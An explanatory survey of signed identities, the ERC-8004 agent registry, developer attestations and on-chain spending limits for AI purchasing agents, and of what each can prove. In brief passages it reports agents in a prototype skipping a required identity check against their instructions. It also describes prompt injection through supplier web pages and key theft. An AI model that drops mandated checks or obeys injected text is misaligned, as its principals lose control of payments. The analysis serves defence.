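# Signed identities, ownership records and on-chain limits for AI agents: what they can and cannot guarantee

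## What are signed identities, ownership records and on-chain limits for AI agents?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A growing number of agents hold a cryptocurrency wallet and pay for things. Developers have proposed three kinds of safeguard for these agents and have put parts of all three into use. A signed identity is an identifier whose holder can prove control of it with a cryptographic key. It also includes signed statements that others make about the identifier, such as a company's statement that it released the agent. An ownership record is a public entry that ties an agent to the account that owns it. ERC-8004, the main Ethereum proposal, defines a registry for these records. An on-chain limit is a rule on amounts, recipients or actions that a blockchain enforces before money moves. Such limits typically rely on a wallet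 that is a program (a smart account) and secondary keys with narrow powers (session keys).

These safeguards attach to keys, accounts and programs on a blockchain, but the AI model that decides what to buy runs elsewhere. Most of the difficulty comes from this separation, because the agent's operator (whoever runs it and can change its model, instructions or tools) can replace the model without changing the keys, accounts or programs.

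The agents discussed here act without a person approving each payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as software with a large language model at its core that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes transactions by itself, and deals directly with outside systems. The definition excludes trading tools that wait for a human to confirm and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

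### Keys, blockchains and digital money

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The owner's software computes a digital signature from the private key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Comparing hashes shows whether two copies are the same, but not whether the file is any good.

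*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain as a bulletin board, a public log that people can add to but nobody can delete from. Many computers agree on the order of the entries, so everyone sees the same finished record and nobody can spend the same coin twice. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs exactly as written when a transaction calls it. Computation on a blockchain is expensive because every validating computer has to repeat every step, and users pay a fee (gas) for it. An agent's model therefore usually runs on an ordinary server, and the blockchain receives only the signed transaction it produces.

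A wallet is the software or device that manages an account's keys and signs with them; the coins themselves are entries on the blockchain. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, describes two types of account. Whoever has the private key controls the first type, and code controls the second, which is a smart contract. Opening an account of the first type costs nothing, so one person can open thousands.

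Most agents pay in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to hold it at a fixed value. They usually use USDC, which is issued by the company Circle and tracks the US dollar. A non-fungible token is a unique token with its own number, so it is well suited to recording who owns a particular thing, such as an agent's registry entry.

A private key is more like cash than a password, because whoever holds it controls the money. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls it a bearer asset. A web service, by contrast, can limit what the access keys it issues can do. Payments on a public blockchain are also final. A language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, and the blockchain executes whichever answer the agent signs.

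### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has at least six parts, though people speak of it as one object. The model produces the decisions. The instructions are text that sets the agent's task and rules. The tools are programs the agent can call, such as a web browser, a supplier's ordering system or the wallet. The memory holds what the agent has kept from earlier work. The keys sign its messages and payments. The host machine is the computer that runs the software connecting these parts.

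Different parties may control each part of an agent. An AI company can update or retire the model. A developer writes the first instructions and an operator edits them later. Outside firms run the tools, a wallet provider may keep the keys, and a cloud company owns the host machine. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats this as the normal case in finance, and cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which outside suppliers had implemented a third of UK financial firms' uses of AI. Even so, the legal principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, is still one identifiable party.

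These ties remain even when the agent has a wallet. Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception, because whoever runs the servers can still switch off an agent that can pay without asking.

### Why agents need identities and money, and why on a blockchain

An agent that needs one data lookup for a few cents can't wait while a purchasing department signs a contract and opens a supplier account. Gong also rules out simply giving the agent an unrestricted company card or private key. Banks offer little help to an agent acting in its own name, since they tie accounts to verified people and firms. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) contrasts this with a cryptographic wallet, which is controlled by holding its keys and requires no verified human identity.

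On the other side of the sale, when an unknown program places an order, the supplier wants to know who owns the program and whether anyone will take responsibility for it. Agents can already publish descriptions of themselves under Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, but Allen and colleagues point out that these descriptions are the agents' own claims and that nobody vouches for them.

The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent sends back a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary, called the facilitator, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The site then delivers what the agent requested. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics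 firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million such payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents, and the processing fee on a card payment that small can exceed the price of the service.

Those counts are weak evidence of how much agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 64% passed between wallets in the same linked cluster, which could be deliberate inflation or a wallet provider's internal bookkeeping. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, began with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains and screened out self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.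 Of the $25.6 million that remained, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service the same price. Both analyses were limited because an agent and a scheduled script leave identical records. As Ling and colleagues write, "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment". Signed identities and ownership records are attempts to supply that information.

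One reason to build identities, ownership records and limits on a public blockchain is that no single company decides who may open an account or whose payment goes through, so an agent from an unknown developer gets the same treatment as anyone else's. The records are also public and very hard to alter, and a supplier can look up an agent's registry entry or past payments without a platform's permission. Finally, smart contracts run as written, so a contract that blocks payments above a daily maximum will still block them if a persuasive email convinces the agent to send more.

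Circle can freeze USDC, and does so when sanctions require it, so an agent that holds USDC still has a gatekeeper. A permanent record preserves false entries as well as true ones. Allen and colleagues add that a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, while nobody has that power by default on a public blockchain. They also note that software can make automatic payments through ordinary financial systems, and they ask blockchain advocates for measured advantages instead of more demonstrations that the technology works. Gong, who is more favourable, still writes that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy" and limits its role to a few functions, including payments, lasting identifiers, auditable records and wallet rules.

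### A purchasing agent and five things that can happen to it

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing agent holds 10,000 USDC and may pay at most 500 USDC a day, only to three named suppliers. One company built the agent, a second runs it, and a third owns it, funded it and is its principal. If the limit works, the balance lasts at least 20 days, whatever the agent decides to buy.

On the first day, the builder has signed a statement about the agent, the registry shows the right owner, and the limits are in place. Then one of the following happens.

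1. The operator replaces the model, perhaps with a newer or cheaper one. The key, the wallet and the registry entry stay as they were.
2. Someone edits the instructions or the tools. A single new sentence could send every order to the dearest of the three suppliers.
3. Someone copies the key. The original goes on working, so the owner may notice nothing until money moves.
4. The owner changes. The third company sells the agent, or another firm buys the third company and the agent with it.
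5. Nobody changes anything, but the agent is misled or loses its memory. A supplier's web page may contain hidden text that the model takes for instructions (prompt injection), or the agent may forget which invoices it has paid and pay them again.

Of these five, only a sale of the agent is normally recorded on the blockchain, and only if the parties choose to record it there. A safeguard's usefulness depends on what it still guarantees after each of the five.

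### Four questions that "verified" runs together

A supplier who asks whether the purchasing agent is "verified" could mean any of four things.

Who signed? The answer is a key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key approved this message.

A person or organisation has to answer for an AI agent and bear the loss when an order goes wrong. Gong insists that delegating to software leaves this responsibility with the human or institutional principal. A registry entry may help to find that party, but Hodge describes the ownership claims in agent registries as voluntary and unverified, and most participants make none.

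The question of what is running covers the model, instructions, tools and memory at the moment of the order. A company can publish the hash of a model so that others can check that their copy is genuine. But Allen and colleagues stress that knowing which model it is does not establish that the model behaves well, and that a record that a model gave a certain answer does not prove that it did.

An agent's permissions define what it may do, such as spend up to 500 USDC a day and buy from three suppliers. They don't guarantee that an order within those limits is sensible.

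The US standards agency NIST divides the field in a similar way. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation, audit trails and prompt injection. Their planned project begins with agents inside a single enterprise, where the organisation can see and control more. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it does not yet cover the supplier dealing with the purchasing agent.

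The four answers change independently of one another, as the purchasing agent shows:

| Event | Who signed? | Who answers for it? | What is running? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Same key | Same owner | Different model | Same limits |
| Edited instructions or tools | Same key | Same owner | Different instructions or tools | Same payment limits, though a new tool may allow other actions |
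| Copied key | Same key, perhaps in a thief's hands | Open to dispute | Possibly no agent at all | Whatever the key allows, for the thief as well |
| New owner | Same key, until someone replaces it | New owner | Possibly no change | Same limits, until someone resets them |
| Misled agent or lost memory | Same key | Same owner | Same model, instructions and tools, with different input or memory | Same limits |

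The signature column barely changes across the five events. A supplier that checks only the signature would treat the purchasing agent the same way after all of them, unless a new owner had replaced the key.

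## What does an agent's signature prove?

The purchasing agent's signature on an order proves only that someone or something with access to the agent's private key signed that exact message. The supplier still doesn't know which model chose the order, whether the same software is trading under ten other names, or whether a thief has a copy of the key. People can easily assume the signature proves more, because an agent's key usually comes with an identifier, a public document and a registry entry, which together look like a description of the agent.

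### Getting an identity and using it

The purchasing agent's identity begins when ordinary software picks a very large random number as the private key and computes the public key from it. Nobody has to approve this, and the AI model isn't involved.

A decentralized identifier (DID) lets an agent change its keys and keep the same name. If the name were the key itself, replacing the key would change the name. A DID is a text string, such as "did:agent:1234", that leads to a public file called the DID document, which lists the public keys that currently count as the agent's. Whoever holds the right private key can edit the list.

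*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for agents, tested on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, where the fees came to less than a dollar. The person or company setting up the identity generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the agent never needs it. The operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. A thief who steals only the operational key can pose as the agent until the administrator removes that key from the document, but can't take over the identifier.

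Since anyone can read a public key, quoting it proves nothing. An agent has to show that it can use the matching private key. If the supplier also uses an agent, the procedure in AgentDID runs as follows:

1. The supplier's agent generates a random number that it has never used before (a nonce) and sends it to the purchasing agent.
2. The purchasing agent puts the nonce in a message, adds whatever signed statements about itself the supplier wants to see (verifiable credentials), and signs the whole message with its operational key.
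3. The supplier's agent looks up the DID document, takes the public key from it and checks the signature.
4. It checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent. Someone who recorded an earlier answer can't reuse it, because that answer contains a different nonce.
5. It checks the credentials: whether it trusts each issuer, whether the issuer's signature is valid, whether the statement is about this DID, and whether it has expired.

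The first four steps establish control of the key. The fifth brings in other people's claims about the agent.

### The registry entry, field by field

A DID document tells a supplier how to check an agent's signatures, but the supplier has to know of the agent already. ERC-8004 adds a public list where strangers can find agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, first proposed a simple entry with a number, a web domain and an account address. The contracts that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on Base and BNB Smart Chain (a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance), work differently. According to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, who studied all three, each agent is now a non-fungible token. Its entry has five parts:

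| Part of the entry | What it holds | What the contract checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | The token's number, which the contract assigns in order of registration | That no other agent in this registry has it |
| Owner | The account that holds the token | That any transfer has the owner's authority |
| Link | The address of the registration file, or nothing at all | Nothing about the file |
| Payment wallet | The account where the agent receives money, at first the owner's own | A signature from the new wallet whenever the owner changes it |
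| Other metadata | Any labelled data, such as a version or a software framework | Nothing about its truth |

An agent's number is unique only within one registry, so its full identifier also includes the blockchain and the registry's address. Agent 22 on Base and agent 22 on Ethereum may be unrelated.

The registration file holds most of what a supplier would want to read: the agent's name and description, its services and their web addresses, any entries it has on other blockchains, the methods it supports for earning trust, and whether it takes x402 payments. The contract never reads any of this, and nobody verifies the entries an agent claims to have on other blockchains. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, adds that keeping these details off the blockchain makes the registry hard to study.

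How easily the file can change depends on the link. When a link contains the whole file or its hash, a new version needs a new link, and setting one leaves a public record on the blockchain. With an ordinary web link, whoever runs the website can replace the file without changing anything on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that 81% of entries on BNB Smart Chain had the file inside the link, while 27% on Base used ordinary web links.

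The entry also doesn't have to contain the key that signs the purchasing agent's orders. The third company may hold the token in its own account and receive refunds in a second account, while the agent signs with a third key. The supplier then needs evidence that the third key belongs with the entry. A DID could supply it. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on Ethereum's developer forum, one developer asked for a DID field in the registry itself, with a check that no two agents used the same DID. In the deployed version, a DID is an optional item in the registration file, so it is another unchecked claim. It is more convincing if the DID document also names the registry entry, because then both the token's owner and the DID's holder have confirmed the connection.

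### What does not follow from a valid signature

A signature is computed from only the private key and the message. An agent's model, instructions, tools and memory are not inputs, so changing any of them doesn't affect whether the next signature is valid. An agent can write "I am running model X" in the message, but the signature proves only that the holder of the key made that claim.

In practice, a separate tool computes the signature, because language models can't carry out the cryptography. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system in which agents from two organisations identified themselves to each other with DIDs, and each agent had a separate signing tool. Another model, or a ten-line script, could call the same tool and get an equally valid signature.

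The models did decide when to call the tools and what to pass on, and they made mistakes often enough to matter. With models of the GPT-4.1 generation, some agents lost data they had already received, and others invalidated signatures by altering the credentials they passed on, for example by dropping or misspelling a field. In one run, an agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough, against their instructions. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a signature protects a supplier only if something on the supplier's side enforces the check. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code, rather than the model, pass on the credentials.

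In the *ERC-8004* thread, an AI developer pointed out that neither ERC-8004 nor Agent2Agent includes the language model in an agent's signature, although agents with different models can behave very differently. The reply was that a service that depends on a particular model should arrange for someone to verify it, by running the job again or by hardware attestation, and that other services can rely on reputation. ERC-8004 provides for such checks through a Validation Registry, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three blockchains by May 2026, so ERC-8004 users had only reputation to rely on.

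A later 2025 draft of the standard, published by Ethereum and since superseded, includes a related warning that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". If the purchasing agent's file says that the agent compares prices before ordering, the registry can show that the file belongs to the entry, but not that the agent does what the file says.

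A signature also doesn't establish that the agent is unique, since one program can have many DIDs or share its key with other programs. Registry numbers don't help much, because anyone who pays the transaction fee can get another. Payment wallets don't reliably distinguish agents either. Xiong and colleagues found that several agents sometimes declare the same wallet, and a payment to it doesn't show which agent earned the money.

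A supplier cannot tell whether an agent's key has been copied. A copied key produces equally valid signatures and also passes the nonce challenge. The nonce stops someone from replaying an old answer, but anyone who holds a copy of the key can sign a new one.

Even an impostor with no key might pass verification. It could tell the supplier that it is the purchasing agent, receive a nonce, and send that nonce to the real agent as its own challenge. The real agent signs it, the impostor returns the signature to the supplier, and every check in the list succeeds. Naming the intended recipient in the signed message would prevent this, but Xu and colleagues do not describe that step.

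Xu and colleagues recognise that proving an agent's identity shows little about its current condition, so they add two checks. In the first, the supplier's agent sends a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching today's date with one tool and computing the text's hash with another. A quick, correct answer shows that whatever is using the key can follow instructions and use those tools. Almost any current model would pass, so the check wouldn't detect that the operator had replaced the model.

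In the second check, both sides compute a hash of their conversation so far, and the purchasing agent signs its hash. If the hashes differ, one side has lost part of the conversation. This could catch some memory loss, but not a forgotten invoice from another supplier. The researchers argue that nobody can fake a match without forging a signature or finding two different texts with the same hash. That argument holds against outsiders, but a dishonest operator already has the key and could hash a saved transcript that the model no longer sees.

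### What the registries hold

By 13 May 2026 the three registries held 173,473 registrations. Xiong and colleagues looked up the link in each entry and tried to fetch the file:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
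| Last update more than a day after registration | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

In total, roughly 12,000 entries, or about 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. A supplier may be able to reach fewer agents than that, because the researchers counted an agent if its file listed a service. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers report no test of whether each one answered. Their closest check was of each agent's ".well-known" address, a standard place on a website for information that other programs read. This check succeeded for 1.2% of agents on Ethereum, 1.9% on Base and almost none on BNB Smart Chain.

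Many of the entries came from bulk registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the largest created 182. More than three quarters of the 98,702 agents with a usable description shared one of 50 texts. These entries aren't necessarily fake. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as a company might when setting up accounts for its customers. But a supplier can't tell whether two entries with the same description represent two agents, one agent registered twice, or none.

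The last row of the table matters most for an agent that changes over time. Hardly any owners updated an entry after the first day, although a website's owner could have edited a file without leaving a trace in the entry. If the purchasing agent's operator replaces the model in its third month, a supplier has little reason to expect the entry to show the change.

The totals depend on what a study covers. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 ERC-8004 identities, more than twice as many, which suggests that it included more blockchains, later registrations or both. The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are operating.

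### Keys that never leave the hardware

Of the problems above, copied keys have the most direct technical remedy. An agent's key is often a file on a disk, as it was in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype, and any program that can read the file can copy it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

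Ganesan proposes to give agents something like passkeys, the keys in phones and laptops that have begun to replace passwords. A separate program, the authenticator, has a security chip generate a private key and sign messages with it. The key never leaves the chip. The agent can request signatures but never holds the key, so a prompt injection can't make it leak the key.

Each key works for a single agent at a single service. The signed message includes the service's web address, which the software running the agent takes from the live connection, so the model cannot choose it. This also defeats an impostor who forwards the supplier's challenge to the real agent, because the agent's answer would name the impostor's address and the supplier would reject it.

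Services would also learn how well the hardware protects a key, on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 means an ordinary software key, and level 2 means a key in a dedicated chip. Level 3 requires an enclave that also isolates the agent's code, though whether anyone can prove what code is running is a separate question. A supplier could accept small orders at level 0 and insist on level 2 for large ones. A named person would have to use their own device to approve each action that the owner lists in advance.

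The design can detect a copied key because every signed message carries a counter that must increase each time. If a thief and the real agent both use the key, the service will sooner or later receive a number no higher than the last one, and it then cancels the key. By then, the thief may already have placed an order. An ordinary Ethereum account also numbers its transactions, but anyone can read the next number from the blockchain, so a thief and the owner can take turns using the key without a conflict.

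Ganesan has not yet built the system, which would connect to code-hosting sites, cloud platforms and similar accounts. A blockchain wallet would need its own version. On most desktop computers, the hardware also can't identify which program requested a signature, and better chips alone won't fix this. The authenticator is meant to sign only for agents it launched, but it enforces this limit in software, which an attacker with administrator rights can bypass. The attacker can't extract the key but can use it on that computer.

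A valid signature from a hardware-bound key shows that someone could use a particular chip, not just that they had a copy of a key file, but it shows nothing about the model.

### If someone can forge signatures

All of this assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Cryptographers require that even an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. Xu and colleagues assume this in their security proof. Nobody has proved that the signatures agents use today meet this requirement. The assumption rests on the belief that computing a private key from a public key would take far too long.

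That belief came under official scrutiny in early December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies made the same call. The new element was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The details remain secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects a range of public reactions. British officials saw "no immediate threat", while the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything based on RSA or elliptic curves,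 the two most common foundations for digital signatures.

Ethereum accounts use elliptic curves, and so do the DID keys in both agent systems described above. Experts disagree about how worried users of these curves should be. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's list of algorithms as a sign that two widely used groups of 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the choices that made Valsorda suspicious. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by some privacy applications, but said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

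Both statements may be right. Ethereum accounts use a different 256-bit curve from the ones Valsorda singled out, but the DID keys in AgentDID's example and in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype belong to one of the groups on Valsorda's list. If both statements are right, an agent's identifier could be in more danger than its wallet. There is no public evidence that anyone has forged either kind of signature.

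An attacker who learned to compute private keys from public ones wouldn't need to steal a key. DID documents publish their public keys, and anyone can work out an Ethereum account's public key once the account has signed a transaction. A security chip wouldn't help, because the attacker wouldn't need access to it, though a counter like Ganesan's might still reveal a second signer. Replacing the key afterwards might not work either. A DID's administrator uses a signature to prove the right to change the document, and if the key behind that signature is equally weak, the attacker can change the document first.

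It is safer to replace the keys before anyone can break them. A DID's holder can do this by updating the DID document, if the system accepts a stronger kind of key. A smart-contract wallet can, in principle, adopt a new signature method and keep its address, so the agent's registry entry could stay the same. Regardless of who is right about the NSA's list, Hurst advises making the planned move sooner and building systems that can change algorithms again without an outage.

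## What does a verified developer's attestation vouch for?

The purchasing agent's signature shows only that someone had access to a key. To learn more, a supplier has to rely on other people's statements about the agent. A developer attestation is a signed statement by or about an agent's developer, for example that a named company released a given version. It is good evidence that the issuer made that exact claim, but how far a supplier can trust the claim depends on how carefully the issuer checked it and what has changed since.

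### A statement about the purchasing agent

Suppose the company that built the purchasing agent issues the following statement as a verifiable credential, which the agent keeps and shows to suppliers:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The builder's DID |
| Subject | The purchasing agent's DID, did:agent:1234 |
| Claim | "We released version 2.3 for this agent, with this manifest hash" |
| Evidence | A link to the list of parts in version 2.3 |
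| Date | 1 October 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Revocation address | A web page where the builder lists the statements it has withdrawn |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above with the builder's private key |

To get the manifest hash, the builder lists the agent's parts, such as the model version, instructions and tools, and hashes the list.

A supplier would check the statement like this:

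1. It looks up the issuer's DID document and takes the public key from there. A key that arrived with the statement would be useless, since a forger could include one too.
2. It checks the signature against the other seven fields. If someone has moved the expiry date, the check fails.
3. It finds out whose DID this is. Anyone can create a DID and claim that it belongs to the builder, so the supplier needs another source, such as the builder's own website.
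4. It checks that the subject is the DID that has just answered its nonce challenge. Otherwise any agent could show a copy of the statement.
5. It checks that the statement hasn't expired.
6. It fetches the revocation list and checks that the statement isn't on it.
7. It downloads the list of parts, computes the hash and compares it with the one in the claim.

If everything matches, the supplier knows that the builder released a version 2.3 with those parts for this agent. The supplier still can't tell whether version 2.3 is placing the order, because the list on the website stays the same whatever the operator is running. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum thread warned against treating a manifest hash as proof of what ran.

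Gong argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. In this example, no single company can honestly sign all of that. The builder knows what it released, the operator knows what is running, and the owner knows what the wallet may spend, so the supplier would need a statement from each.

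Anyone checking an agent's credentials would also need a reason to trust each issuer. In the prototype that Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built, an agent that still has to request its credentials starts with a basic one from the software that deployed it. Other organisations can't check this credential because they don't have its issuer's public key. A fuller credential is useful to another organisation only if that organisation already recognises whoever signed it. The researchers leave open who should decide which issuers deserve trust, but suggest adapting eIDAS, an EU regulation that provides for official lists of trusted issuers.

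### Four claims that look alike

A "verified developer" label could rest on any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a signature can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checked the developer's legal identity | Company records, and proof that the applicant represents the company | That a named checker reached this conclusion |
| The developer released this file | The file's hash and the developer's public key | Nearly the whole claim, unless someone stole the key |
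| An auditor examined this version | The version's hash and the audit's scope, method and results | Who the auditor was and which version it examined, but not how well |
| The agent is safe | Knowledge of how it will act on inputs nobody has seen yet | Only that someone holds this opinion |

Even the identity claim can be weaker or stronger. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification for tying an agent to a web domain. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on the specification, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). In the Agent Name Service example, an agent passes three checks, which show that it belongs to a domain, has a current registration and holds the right key. A fraudster's agent could pass all three, even with a domain registered the same day. A check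 of legal identity goes further. The company Vouched already sells one for agents, modelled on the checks that banks make on their customers.

No issuer has the evidence for the safety claim. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. An issuer can honestly sign a narrower audit result, such as the agent's score on a named test of resistance to prompt injection, and a supplier can decide how much that score matters.

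### Signing code and models

The easiest claim to support is that a developer released a file. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it, and anyone with a copy can recompute the hash and check the signature. This works for a program and for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It does not work for a model that the agent reaches over the internet, because neither the builder nor the supplier has a file to hash. The builder can sign only the model's name and has to trust the AI company to keep serving the same model under that name.

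Many AI companies also publish a model card, a document about a model's training, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues class model cards as disclosures rather than credentials, because there is no cryptographic link between the card and the model someone is running.

A signed file may still contain something that its published source code does not. To address this, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which designs a secure relay between agents and AI models, has the operator publish the source code and enter the release in a public log. Each user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code and builds the program from it. The user then accepts the release only if the build matches the published program and the log entry is valid. Because everyone can see every release in the log, it is hard to give one victim a special version unnoticed. The paper concedes that a malicious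 author could still hide something that reviewers miss. The method also suits a small relay better than a whole purchasing agent, which has far more code to review.

### The Validation Registry

ERC-8004 provides a Validation Registry for audit results. In the superseded 2025 draft from Ethereum, the agent's owner or an authorised address posts a request that names a validator and links to the work to be checked. Only that validator can answer, giving a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed) and, optionally, a link to evidence and a label. The contract stores the answer and the time of the last update.

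According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a validator can check an agent's work by running the job again, confirming that the agent ran inside an enclave, or verifying a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. Validators who rerun the job can stake money, which they lose if they answer dishonestly.

The draft leaves such penalties to each validation scheme and lets the agent's owner choose any validator, even a friend. A supplier therefore has to judge the validator before relying on the number.

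The number can also mislead when the validator is honest. In the *ERC-8004* thread, someone who runs a service that judges whether an agent's proposed action is sound gave the example of a "caution" verdict with a confidence of 0.78, which the registry would show as 78. A supplier could easily read that as a decent pass. The same contributor asked for standard labels to separate opinions from repeated computations, and noted that nobody can objectively fine a validator for a single bad opinion, so it has to be held accountable through its published record.

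So far this is mostly a plan. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the Validation Registry only on test networks, and in May Xiong and colleagues could not find a live copy. By September, according to Singh, its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with enclave specialists, and it was still not among the official live contracts. Teams that wanted validation were using particular companies' services instead. A proposed extension, discussed in the forum thread *ERC-8294*, would let a network of validators answer a request instead of a single validator. The network could require one pass, a majority or unanimity, and the stricter rules would make it harder for an owner to rely on one friendly validator.

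### ERC-8126's risk scores

ERC-8126, a proposed standard that Ethereum publishes, defines a risk score for agents in the ERC-8004 registry. Companies called verification providers compute it on their own servers and may charge for it. They start from the agent's registration file, which the agent's owner controls, and run up to five checks, each scored from 0 (lowest risk) to 100:

| Check | What the provider examines |
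|---|---|
| Token | Whether the smart contract listed in the file exists and has known weaknesses |
| Media | Whether someone has manipulated the agent's picture |
| Contract code | Common flaws in the smart-contract code listed in the file |
| Website | Whether the agent's web address responds and is reasonably secure |
| Wallet | Whether the wallet has past transactions or appears in databases of known threats |

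None of the five is about the model, its instructions or its tools. If the purchasing agent's operator replaced the model, the score would stay the same.

ERC-8126's overall risk score is the plain average of the checks that apply, so low scores on other checks can hide a serious problem. Suppose the wallet belongs to a known thief and scores 100, while the other four checks, including the one on the profile picture, score 0. The average is 20, which ERC-8126 classes as "low risk".

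The sample code in ERC-8126 gives every agent the same five scores (25, 30, 30, 15 and 20), which average 24. The code is only a template, but its output looks just like the result of a real inspection. The proposal calls for a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the verification took place without revealing the details. The sample instead produces a hash of the result and the time, which doesn't prove that anyone checked the agent.

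The two standards also use opposite scales. ERC-8126 lets providers post risk scores, where higher means riskier, to the Validation Registry, where 100 means a pass. If a provider posted a critical risk score of 95 without converting it, a dangerous agent would appear to have a nearly perfect score.

The proposal warns that a result holds only "at a point in time" and doesn't guarantee future behaviour, and that providers could collude with malicious agents. For important dealings, it suggests using several independent providers.

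### Auditing code that nobody may see

Many developers won't publish their agent's code, so suppliers can't review it. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a supplier may then be able to confirm that a program with a certain hash is running, without learning anything about what the program does.

Allen and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a language model audits the code inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. The developer loads the private code into the enclave together with an auditing program that anyone can inspect. The processor then signs a report containing the code's hash and the model's verdict, and the code never leaves the enclave. A supplier can later compare that hash with the hash of the software the agent is running, if hardware attestation can establish the second hash.

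Source code and the program built from it have different hashes, so an audit of the source doesn't automatically apply to the program. Imamura therefore adds a second enclave, which builds the program and signs a report containing both hashes. Imamura's partial prototype runs an existing scanner for common security flaws on a Python script and produces the signed report, but it doesn't carry out the supplier's side of the check.

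It is harder to say how far to trust the verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, a 2025 proposal for such audits, offers only a "soft guarantee". The most detailed test so far suggests that this caution was sensible. In that test, described in *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) had a model answer questions about 21 published research codebases, allowing only true, false, unsure or error as answers. A second model turned broad questions into narrow ones and drew the conclusions.

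When Rowstron supplied the wrong research paper for each codebase, the system correctly concluded every time that the code didn't match the paper. It was less consistent in judging whether the code was complete, of good quality and cryptographically correct. 18 of its 63 answers to those questions changed between the two runs, even though the questions had nothing to do with the paper. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. For a supplier, this means a developer with a borderline agent might pass on a second attempt.

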